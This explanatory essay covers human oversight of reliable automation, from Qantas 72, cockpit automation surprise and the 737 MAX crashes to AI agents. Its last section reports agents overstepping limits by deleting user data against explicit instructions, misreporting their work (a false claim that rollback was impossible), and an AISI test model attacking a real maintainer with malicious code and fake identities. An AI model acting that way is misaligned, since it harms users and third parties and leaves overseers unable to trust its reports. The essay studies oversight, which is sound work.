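# How rare, unexplained failures in reliable systems affect human oversight

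## The human monitor and the rare unexplained failure

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does, checking it, and stopping or overriding it when it goes wrong. The operator is the person who does this, such as a pilot with the autopilot engaged, a doctor reading a computer's dosing advice, or a programmer supervising an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps). Oversight is hard to sustain when the system almost never fails, and harder still if the operator can't make sense of a failure when it happens. An airline accident in 2008 illustrates most of the problem.

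### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth in clear weather, with the autopilot holding 37,000 feet. At 12:40 local time one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which measure quantities such as airspeed, altitude and position, began sending short bursts of wrong data. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded, contradictory signals that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, saw that speed and altitude were fluctuating on his display but steady on the first officer's display and the standby instruments, so he flew by those.

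Two minutes after the first bad data, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below level. Sullivan pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, while the crew were working through fault messages, the nose dropped again, to 3.5 degrees below level. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth, a remote airport in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

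The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, spent three years on the case. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains that an aircraft stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing, is too high. The flight control computers therefore push the nose down when the measured angle is too high. To guard against a faulty unit, the computers compared the readings from all three units. If one of the two readings they normally used jumped away from the others, they held the previous value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next reading as valid, even if it was a second spike. On flight 72 the second spike read 50.6 degrees. The computers averaged it with the reading from a healthy unit to get 26 degrees, and moved the elevators to 10 degrees nose-down, close to the largest such correction the system could make.

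The crew's screen showed a fault in the inertial half of unit 1 but none in the air-data half, which was producing the harmful numbers, because the unit's self-tests weren't designed to detect this kind of error. The crew could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the air-data half. No message or procedure recommended this, and the ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably expect a crew to work it out in two minutes. The pilots knew of no connection between a problem with the displays and the flight controls.

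The airline's engineers, whom the crew reached by satellite phone, did not settle the matter either. They noticed that the fault messages had unit 1 in common, but half an hour after the trouble began they still had no action to recommend. Sullivan suspected one of the flight control computers, which the crew had reset shortly before the second dive. The Illawarra Mercury's *The untold story of QF72* recounts that he told his second officer to leave it alone from then on. His guess was sensible but wrong. When the crew later switched that computer off, the warnings continued.

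Sullivan told AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet, that he remembered thinking, "I don't know what's happening." He flew the rest of the way by hand. The ATSB found this understandable given the crew's falling trust in the aircraft's systems, but noted that the fault would not have affected the second autopilot. Using it could have reduced his workload but would not have prevented another dive.

The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. That rate, below 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, was within the range that certification guidance allowed for a failure of this severity. Twenty-eight million hours is about 2,000 times the 13,592 hours Sullivan had logged. The data fault had occurred three times in over 128 million hours of unit operation.

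The origin of the spikes remains unknown, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025). The unit's processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, so that an altitude, for example, went out as an angle of attack. But engineers heated the unit, shook it, X-rayed it and exposed it to radio interference without reproducing the fault. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault and transmissions from a nearby naval station all unlikely. A high-energy particle striking a chip remained possible, but there was too little evidence to decide. Even without knowing the cause, Airbus was able to rewrite the algorithm that had let the spikes through.

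The same unit had malfunctioned on the same aircraft on 12 September 2006, producing half an hour of spurious warnings with no effect on the flight path. That crew eventually noticed a weak, flickering fault light and switched off the unit's air-data half. Ground staff realigned the unit, tested it, found nothing wrong and returned it to service.

The cause of a rare failure can stay in dispute for a long time. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in smooth air near Tampa, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt the data in its flight computers. Passengers suing both companies instead blame a changeover between computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*.

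### What makes an action baffling

A baffling action is one that a competent operator cannot explain at the time from what they know of the system. The word "competent" excludes a novice's confusion. "At the time" matters because an explanation can come too late to help those on board, as it did when the ATSB eventually explained most of flight 72. Because the definition depends on what the operator knows, the same behaviour can baffle one crew but not another.

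On 27 December 2008, less than three months after the October dive, a different unit on another Qantas A330 developed the same data fault. Airbus had by then issued a procedure telling crews to switch off both halves of a unit that showed the fault message. The crew switched off the air-data half 28 seconds after the fault began and returned to Perth without a dive. The recorder had not yet shown any angle-of-attack spikes, so the procedure may not have prevented a dive, but it removed the possibility of one. Nobody understood the trigger any better than in October, but for the pilots the fault had become a known error that they could recognise and respond to. Operators seldom need to know more than which part has failed, what it might do next, and how to stop it.

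A frequent fault can stay unexplained for years and still confuse hardly anyone. The same model of data unit sometimes "dozes", meaning it stops sending data until someone restarts it. The manufacturer identified about 100 cases a year in 2008 and 2009, though the true number was probably much higher, and its engineers never found the cause. But the crew gets fault messages, the other two units keep working, and a restart on the ground clears the problem. Because the fault recurs, engineers also have statistics to work with and a reason to write advice.

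Operators can also misunderstand a system that is behaving correctly. After the second dive on flight 72, the automatic trim stopped working, and the crew concluded that the flight controls had fallen back to their most basic mode. The controls had fallen back to an intermediate mode, in which the trim usually works, but a particular sequence of faults had disabled it. The designers could explain this, and better training or a clearer display would prevent the misunderstanding. No training could have covered the dives, because the manufacturer did not know they were possible. Both cases are automation surprises, events in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect. They can look exactly alike to a pilot, which is part of the difficulty, because the pilot should patiently consult a manual in the first case but take control in the second.

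### From doer to monitor

The autopilot had been flying the aircraft at cruise for more than two and a half hours when the fault began. Sullivan had returned from a rest break seven minutes earlier, and the second officer had been in the right-hand seat for about a minute. These arrangements are ordinary on a long flight, and the ATSB did not criticise them. They also show how automation changes an operator's job from flying the aircraft, or running the chemical plant, to watching a machine do it and waiting for exceptions.

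In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic analysis of this change, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining duties are to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes the operator less able to do either.

Taking over requires skill and knowledge of the system, and both fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore no longer be good at running the process. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. The operator also needs a current picture of what the process is doing, and that takes time to build. Bainbridge pointed out that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their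 shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time, and must act with a much less complete picture.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. On flight 72, the unit's self-tests served as the alarm, and they missed the critical fault.

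Bainbridge also observed that designers often install a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person. The operator then cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Her last irony, which follows from the others, is that the most successful systems may require the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to intervene and so no longer get that training from the work itself.

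The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, without an experiment of its own, and some of its claims are stronger than others. The half-hour limit concerns people watching a display on which very little happens, so it may not apply to pilots, who have more to do. The point about practice has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies persisted. Sullivan's account is also consistent with the point about practice. He told Flight Safety Australia that nothing in his airline training had helped him that day, and that he had relied on his years as a US Navy fighter pilot, where loss-of-control training had taught him to release the stick. This is one pilot's testimony about one flight, but it matches Bainbridge's fear that automation depends on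 skills its operators acquired elsewhere and later generations might not have.

None of this is a case against automation. According to figures cited in the Illawarra Mercury, deaths in accidents involving larger passenger aircraft fell from 773 in 2007 to 258 in 2016, while the number of flights rose by almost a quarter. But as systems become more reliable, operators have fewer failures to learn from. Bainbridge advised training operators in general strategies, since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

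### Counting rare failures

Three quantities describe how well any checker, human or automatic, copes with rare failures. The base rate is the share of actions or cases that are bad. The hit rate is the share of bad ones the checker catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of good ones it flags. The table uses invented figures: 100,000 actions, a base rate of 0.1 percent, a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

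| | Bad actions | Good actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of this checker's 1,089 flags, about one in twelve, point to anything bad, even though the checker seems accurate. If the base rate falls to one in 100,000 and the checker stays the same, the proportion drops to roughly one in 1,100. The person who reviews the flags will then spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

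The base rate depends heavily on what is counted. From 2003 to 2008, the Qantas A330 fleet recorded 119 events in which a data unit reported a fault, and three of them were the dangerous kind. That is one in 40 reported faults, or about one per 104,000 flight hours. The engineers who cleared the unit in 2006 were therefore dealing with a type of report that was nearly always harmless. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009) notes that for most such reports, ground checks found no fault and the units then worked normally. The engineers' test also had almost no chance of detecting this particular fault, because restarting the unit made it disappear. The ATSB thought the engineers had good reasons to look no further.

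Three responses to rare, unexplained failures recur in the research. In over-trust, which psychologists call complacency, operators who have seen a system work well for a long time check it less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. In abandonment, or disuse, an operator gives up a system that would still have done better than the alternative, sometimes after a single baffling error. In normalization of deviance, a group gradually comes to accept events that it once counted as warnings under its own standards.

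## Automation surprise in aviation

Research on automation surprise began in the cockpit. In the 1980s, airlines introduced aircraft in which screens replaced most of the dials and a flight management computer could follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher working for NASA, observed and surveyed the crews who flew them. He summarized the questions pilots most often asked about the automation as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" (repeated in Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). In his survey, about 55 percent of experienced Boeing 757 pilots agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

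Sarter and Woods gave the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and got similar results. Of the 104 pilots who had never flown such a cockpit before, 72 percent said that the automation still surprised them, compared with 42 percent of the 19 pilots who had. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and pilots with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But the survey also collected descriptions of incidents, which show how the surprises happened.

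Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings published a handbook chapter on the subject, *Automation Surprises*, in 1997. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) made clear that the term also covers things the automatic flight system fails to do, so an aircraft that flies past the point where it should have started descending counts as much as one that dives.

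### How a surprise develops

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does with the pilot's instructions. The 737-300 offered at least five ways to change altitude, each with its own rules. A pilot can therefore make a mode error, doing what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. In one cockpit that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots used the same display to enter vertical speed and descent angle. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees, and the active mode determined which the aircraft flew.

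Modes can also change without a command from the pilot. The system may switch modes when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to keep it within safe limits. The 737-300 pilots reported 28 such changes. Most often, the system had left vertical speed mode because the airspeed had drifted out of range, and the aircraft could then climb or descend at a very different rate from the one the pilots had selected.

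The cockpit shows mode changes only weakly. The labels for the active modes are spread over several displays, and the pilot has to find and combine them, then work out what they imply. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) borrows the phrase "strong, silent, and wrong" for automation that has great authority and gives little sign of what it is doing. Barshi argues that designers can't rule out every error, but they can make the automation's actions easier to see.

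Pilots interpret weak signals using a mental model, an understanding of how the system works and what it will do next. They tend to stay with a few familiar modes, so gaps in the model can remain hidden for years. Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator, and one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." The scenario included an aborted takeoff, and thirteen pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Only four handled the automation correctly, and one of those said he had just followed the standard procedure. Some pilots could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

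The pilot's expectations can therefore come to differ from the system's actual settings without anyone noticing. According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, which may leave too little time to recover. In 1990, the pilot of an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the selection activated "open descent", a mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew realized this ten seconds before the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

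### Three causes that look alike from the seat

At Bangalore the automation did what its designers intended, but the pilot misunderstood it. The same thing happened in a less serious incident from the 737-300 survey. Air traffic control had held a crew at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not corrected the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where they expected to descend, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path. This looked like a malfunction to the crew, but it all resulted from the cruise altitude they had left uncorrected.

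The automation itself is sometimes wrong, as on Qantas flight 72. Nobody on board can always tell whether it is, because the evidence is sometimes in a component that the crew can't inspect.

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, tried to identify what had triggered the surprise in 234 reports that pilots submitted to a US safety database in 2012. They could not establish the trigger in 21 cases. Of the other 213, 66 percent began with something the pilots did, usually while responding to an instruction from air traffic control or an equipment problem. The automation or another aircraft system apparently triggered 24 percent. This last figure is uncertain because pilots who suspected a malfunction often called maintenance but rarely reported what the engineers found. The analysts could therefore seldom confirm a fault, even though they had written accounts and more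 time than a crew has in flight.

Surprise differs from startle, although the two often occur together. Landman (2017) describes surprise as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. Startle is a more physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A pilot may be surprised but not startled when an aircraft slowly drifts off course, and may be startled by a loud bang even when expecting it. The distinction matters for training because practice at staying calm does not correct a faulty mental model, and a pilot with a good model may struggle to use it in the first seconds after being startled.

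### How common surprises are, and who is to blame

Safety databases leave out most surprises that had no consequences. To include these, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise*. The pilots reported about three surprises a year each, or roughly one every 110 flights at the median of 28 flights a month. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) report that 90 percent of the events did not put the aircraft in an undesired state, and only one damaged the aircraft. They estimate that about once every three years, a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

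De Boer and Dekker used the same survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey had attributed it to a lapse by the individual pilot, who trusts the automation too much, checks it less (complacency), loses track of the situation, and is then surprised. Amy Rankin and colleagues regarded surprise as a normal part of making sense of a complex system. Pilots continually compare what they see with what they expect, and when the two occasionally don't match, they have to revise their understanding. An airline that accepts the first explanation should focus on pilots' attention, while one that accepts the second should improve its displays and train crews on ambiguous situations.

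| Question put to pilots | Individual lapse predicts | Sensemaking predicts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change; 9% a marked fall |
| Who or what revealed the problem? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness | Gaps in knowledge of the system | 63% named "system malfunction" |

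De Boer and Dekker conclude that the answers favour sensemaking on all three questions, but the case is weaker than they suggest. A survey of remembered surprises can't include those the pilot never noticed, and in Trippe and Mauro's reports, air traffic controllers spotted the problem before the pilots, or at the same moment, a fifth of the time.

The pilots' answers about causes are the most doubtful. Neither explanation predicted that most pilots would blame a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker point out that "malfunction" can mean a broken system, a system that works as built but not as its designer intended, or a pilot's misunderstanding of a system that is working properly. Because certified aircraft systems seldom break, they assume that most pilots meant a misunderstanding, and they count the answers as support for sensemaking. They may well be right, but they had no flight data to check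 this. They also report that pilots cited too much trust as a cause in only 12 percent of cases, but that figure is 38 mentions out of 315 reasons. Those 38 mentions equal 21 percent of the 180 surprises, close to the 19 percent the paper gives for lack of knowledge.

The survey is good evidence that surprises are common and mostly harmless, and that most pilots say they trust the system as much after a surprise as before. It does not show which explanation is right, and each could be true of different events.

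### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, two crews flying the same aircraft within ten hours of each other experienced the same fault. One crew landed safely and the other crashed, and neither crew knew what was wrong.

The fault involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to make it handle like the previous model. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It read the angle of attack from a single sensor, and if the reading went above a threshold, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

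Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain why the stabiliser's behaviour looked unpredictable from the cockpit. If the autopilot drove the stabiliser nose-down by mistake, the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing had disabled that cut-off while MCAS, another automatic system that moved the stabiliser nose-down, was active, because MCAS had to work against a pilot who was pulling back. Pulling back therefore stopped the autopilot's movement but not MCAS's, and nothing in the cockpit showed which system was moving the stabiliser. The flight manual and the training did not mention MCAS.

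*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's national investigator, KNKT, recounts both flights. On 28 October, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a nearly new Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated faults. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the test after installation did not reveal the error.

That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta. At liftoff, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, switched on and ran for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain saw a warning that the two airspeed displays disagreed, compared them, and concluded that his own was wrong. He handed the controls to the first officer before checking both displays against the standby instrument, which confirmed his conclusion. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat then noticed that the aircraft was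 diving. The first officer corrected it, but the nose-down movements kept returning, and after the third he said the column was too heavy to hold.

The captain treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a known type of failure with its own checklist, and cut the power to the stabiliser motor, which stopped the movement. A few minutes later he switched the power back on, and the nose-down movement returned almost immediately. He switched it off again, still not knowing the cause, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

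The pilot flew on to Jakarta because the aircraft was controllable and none of his three checklists included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. This was an unusual choice. Of 30 flights with an active stick shaker in Boeing's records from 2001 to 2018, 24 returned or diverted and five continued, including this one. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported the investigators' early view that the flight should not have continued.

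In the maintenance log, the captain recorded disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the control column feels. He did not record that the stick shaker had activated, which he took to be a consequence of the other faults, or that he had cut power to the stabiliser. The aircraft lacked the alert that would have pointed to the angle-of-attack sensors, so he could not report it. The engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector, got good test results and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. The captain also filed an electronic safety report, which did mention that the automatic trim had run "to the wrong direction", which he blamed on the difference in airspeeds. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 a.m., two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

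The next crew took off as flight 610 at about 6:20. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the previous evening's log entry. The stick shaker again started at takeoff. This time the captain kept the controls and asked for the checklist on unreliable airspeed, which the first officer needed more than a minute to find. For over five minutes the captain used his thumb switch to undo each nose-down movement. Barshi and colleagues count 21 activations of MCAS before he asked the first officer to take over. The captain did not mention what he had been doing with the switch. The first officer pressed it too briefly to compensate, and the recording ended a minute after he took control. All 189 people on board died.

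Roger Cox, a retired US accident investigator, asked in Fortune (2018) why one crew could cope and the next could not. Two flights are too few for a firm answer, but their differences suggest some reasons. The first captain had given up the controls, so he was free to watch the stabiliser, and a third pilot was watching too. He also treated the problem as a familiar one with a known remedy, even though he was wrong about the cause. The second captain's remedy worked for as long as he applied it, but he never described it, so it was lost when he handed over the controls. MCAS also stayed off for more than two minutes early in the second flight because the flaps were extended. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but the crew had no way of knowing this and retracted them.

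A crew can cope with a failure it cannot explain if it can find an action that stops the failure and tell the next person what that action is.

### Stabilise first, explain later

Pilots learn to restore a safe state before they look for the cause, though this doesn't come naturally. In Flying's *What's It Doing Now?*, an airline pilot recalls that when his aircraft unexpectedly rolled into a turn after a colleague's input error, he was perplexed and tried to work out why. He says pilots correct an unexpected climb or descent at once, but tend to start thinking about an unexpected turn. He advises levelling the wings first and troubleshooting afterwards. An airline trainer similarly told Woods and Sarter that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off."

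The rule is valuable because pilots can follow it without diagnosing the problem. Leveling the wings is a good start whether the pilot has misunderstood the system, the system has failed, or nobody can tell which. The rule also lets pilots put off the hard reasoning until any startle has worn off. Following it doesn't always require switching off all the automation. In 55 percent of the cases where Trippe and Mauro could determine how the crew recovered, the pilots used some level of automation.

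The rule works only if the pilot notices in time, and the crew at Bangalore did not. Barshi recommends what he calls "proper paranoia", in which operators expect even a very reliable system to do something strange at any minute. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow through years when nothing happens. The pilot also needs the skill to take over. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats Bainbridge's warning that a supervisor without that skill would be useless in a takeover.

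Finding the cause can also seem less urgent once the aircraft is stable. About twelve minutes after leaving Denpasar, the first Lion Air captain told air traffic control that the problem had been resolved. He had contained it, but the faulty sensor was still on the aircraft, and the engineers looked elsewhere because of what he wrote in the log.

The rule fails altogether when the usual safe state is not safe. Pilots who distrust the automation fly by hand, but MCAS operated only in manual flight. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX developed the same kind of false reading shortly after takeoff. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and this crew had supposedly been reminded how to disable it. They cut the power to the stabiliser, as the first Lion Air crew had done. But according to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, they then could not adjust the stabiliser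 by hand, and the aircraft crashed.

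## Unexplained actions by AI agents

MCAS was a conventional program. The same sensor readings produced the same commands, and engineers who knew where to look could find the rule responsible. Most of what an AI agent does follows no rule that anyone wrote. Its language model receives the user's request and a record of the steps so far, then generates text, some of which is commands. Software called a harness runs the commands and returns the results to the model, which generates the next step. The user may look only at the final result.

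Between July 2025 and April 2026, three agents deleted data that their users wanted to keep. Most of the evidence comes from the users' own posts, and accounts differ on some details.

### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. According to press coverage reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days when he told it to "freeze" the code. He came back to find that it had deleted the app's live database of executive contacts. The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback worked.

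The incident was partly an ordinary failure of access control, because an agent doing development work had permission to delete live data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. Bad access control does not explain why the agent changed anything during a freeze, or why it made a false statement about the rollback. Lemkin suspected that it had either made up the answer or lacked information about which recovery options existed.

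Summer Yue directs alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab. TechBriefly (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent, had performed well for weeks on her low-stakes test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. TechBriefly reports that she lost more than 200 emails, while the entry on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only an attempt to delete them.

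The agent only needed to read Yue's mail to make suggestions, but it could also delete it, and she had no working way to stop it remotely. Those were ordinary faults, but it is harder to explain why the agent broke an explicit instruction after weeks of good behaviour. The most likely cause is context compaction, which Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the harness compresses the earlier part. The instruction to wait may have been lost in the process. If so, the test inbox may have been too small to reveal the problem, however long the trial lasted. Yue herself was not sure of the cause. She had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and thought she might have missed something.

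The third deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and had given it explicit safety rules. His post lists earlier failures of Cursor at other customers but none at PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when a login credential did not match. It searched for another key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database.

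Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletion. Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and its staff rebuilt bookings from payment records and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway and PocketOS later recovered the data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He was right about the size of the loss, since a narrower key would have made the same command harmless, but the key's permissions do not explain why an agent with a routine task and a login problem began deleting storage.

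Engineers can limit what an AI agent can destroy without knowing why it acts as it does. Airbus did something similar after flight 72, when it stopped bad data from reaching the flight controls without learning where the data came from. But an operator deciding whether to let the agent continue needs to know more than how much it can destroy.

### What a confession can establish

All three users asked the agent for an explanation and got one. Tom's Hardware quotes the Replit agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking." The PocketOS agent gave a long list of the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treated this as an admission, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing."

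An AI agent's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it. A language model keeps no log of the computation behind each command. When a user asks for a reason, the model generates new text, working mainly from the earlier messages and commands, the rules and the question, all of which the user could also read. The explanation may be correct, but it may equally be a plausible story of the kind that people tell about mistakes. If an agent says it "panicked", for example, it is using a word for a human state, which a list of commands could not confirm.

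Some of the PocketOS confession can be checked. Crane knew that nobody had asked for a deletion, and he found the quoted rules consistent with Cursor's documentation and his own project's settings. But no log can establish that the agent "guessed", which is the only cause the confession offers. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

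The user's question also affects the answer. Yue asked her agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. It replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Her question had just restated the instruction, so the agent could have given the same reply whether or not the original had survived. The reply therefore doesn't rule out the theory that compaction had removed the original.

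Agents can also misreport the current state of a system. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper by researchers at Harvard, MIT and other institutions, found that agents sometimes reported finishing a task when the system showed otherwise, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Agents of Chaos paper raises agentic AI questions* (2026). If Lemkin had believed the agent about the rollback, he would have given up on recoverable data. A practical rule is to check the database first and treat the agent's account as a claim to verify.

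Pilots also misremember events, so accident investigators rely on flight recorders. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the log of its commands and their results. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which is better evidence than a later admission because the model produced it before anyone complained. This reasoning can still be misleading, as it was in an incident at a British government laboratory.

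### An attack the model called harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

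The agents were running under unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. A faulty prompt had made some runs look impossible to solve by the intended route, and no instruction ruled out contact with outsiders. The runs also had no dedicated monitor. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network.

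Unlike the ATSB, investigators of an AI agent's behaviour can return to a saved point, change one fact and run the agent again. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started with the summary of the session from just before the model submitted its malicious code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the same situation.

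With about four added facts, the model's usual answer became that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run the investigators observed, even with all 16 facts in the summary. When they also added a section stating that it must not attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

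Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they did not test this. Whatever the cause, an operator who asks an agent in advance whether it would do something harmful can get a sensible answer that predicts little about what it will do.

The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. Mythos 5 often asserted on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's instruction file for AI coding tools, which any programmer who uses such tools might have. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that contained an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Models sometimes recognise that they are in a simulation, as they were here, and the investigators thought this might partly explain why the seventh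 model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better.

### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

An agent can behave differently each time it receives the same request. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. A different choice early on can lead to a different command, result and next step. A user who repeats the task after a failure may therefore see it succeed and learn very little about the failure.

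Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated errors that a model makes consistently from those that vary between attempts. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much individual attempts scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of the total error, and it runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

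Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times and succeeds in nine. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.9. The bias is 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01, and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Variance therefore accounts for 90 percent of the total error of 0.10, and this share is the agent's error-incoherence. An agent that failed all ten attempts would have an error-incoherence of zero.

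Any rare failure on a single repeated task will look inconsistent when measured by error-incoherence, so the measure is informative only across many tasks. If one agent fails once in every 1,000 attempts at each of its tasks, and another always fails one task in 1,000 and never fails the others, both have the same failure rate, but the error-incoherence is 99.9 percent for the first and zero for the second. An engineer who finds the second agent's bad task can reproduce the failure, study it and write a warning, but might need a thousand attempts to see the first agent fail again.

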